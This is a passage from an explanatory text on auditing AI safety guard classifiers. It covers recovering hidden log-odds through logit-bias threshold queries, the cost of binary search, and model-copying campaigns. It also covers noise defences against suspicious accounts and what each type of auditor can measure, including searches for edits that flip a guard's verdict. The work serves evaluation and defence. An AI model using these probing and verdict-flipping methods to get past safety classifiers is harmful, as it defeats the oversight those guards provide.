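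Users who see only a guard's label can still learn about its score if the service lets them adjust the logits. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number to one token's logit before the model picks its answer. If the guard can choose only between the two verdict tokens and always picks the likelier one, adding 0.85 to the "unsafe" logit makes it answer "unsafe" exactly when its original probability of "unsafe" was at least 0.3.

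An auditor can find the log-odds by repeating the query with different numbers, each time halving the interval that contains them. Starting from a range of −20 to 20, nine queries narrow the interval to a width of 0.08. This is practical for a few hundred texts but slow for an attack that scores thousands of edits.

Plaud and colleagues found that some measurements need only one query per text. They tested four open models on two sets of questions while simulating a service that hides its scores. They fitted a temperature by asking about one random threshold per question, and it achieved over 98% of the improvement available with full access to the probabilities. When they reconstructed the scores first, they needed five or six queries per question to do as well.

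Their recommended way of drawing thresholds favours values near 0 and 1, but fewer than 1% of the thresholds drawn have log-odds above 10 or below −10. To measure how saturated a guard is, an auditor should choose thresholds directly in log-odds, for example at 5, 10 and 15.

Developers have a reason to hide detailed scores. Someone can try to copy a model by sending it many inputs and training a new model to reproduce its answers, and this is much more efficient with scores than with labels because scores also show how the model rates the alternatives. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of coordinated campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, with more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts. A guard with two verdicts reveals less per query than a model with many classes, but its score still shows how close each text is to the decision boundary.

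*Caliber* proposes adding random noise to the logits of suspicious accounts while other users get exact scores. Because a wrongly suspected user would get less accurate scores but keep access, the provider could flag accounts more freely. An auditor who sends thousands of similar texts could easily look suspicious and might then receive distorted margins without knowing it. Averaging 16 answers to the same text would cut the typical error to a quarter if the noise were new each time, but the provider can tie the noise to the input so that a repeated query returns the same wrong score.

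What an auditor can measure therefore depends on their relationship with the developer.

| Auditor | Likely access | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Weights, logits at every stage, deployed threshold | All seven steps, including searches that follow the gradient |
| Outside, with privileged access | Depends on the agreement, for example exact verdict logits and the threshold but no weights | Saturation, margins, flips, and searches guided by scores or verdicts |
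| Member of the public | A label or the chatbot's reply, sometimes a few log-probabilities or a logit bias | Flips and the number of edits they took, sometimes approximate log-odds |

An outside auditor without the weights could write the gradient search and have the developer run it. The developer could then return the altered texts, their verdicts and a histogram of the margins. These results would be of little use for copying the guard. The auditor could check the verdicts by submitting the same texts to the public service, but would have to trust the histogram or arrange to watch the run.

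If a guard's weights are published, an outside tester can do nearly everything an internal auditor can. But the tester may not know the deployed threshold, which each operator sets and may not disclose. Without it, the tester can report how far the log-odds moved but can't calculate what fraction of the margin was lost.
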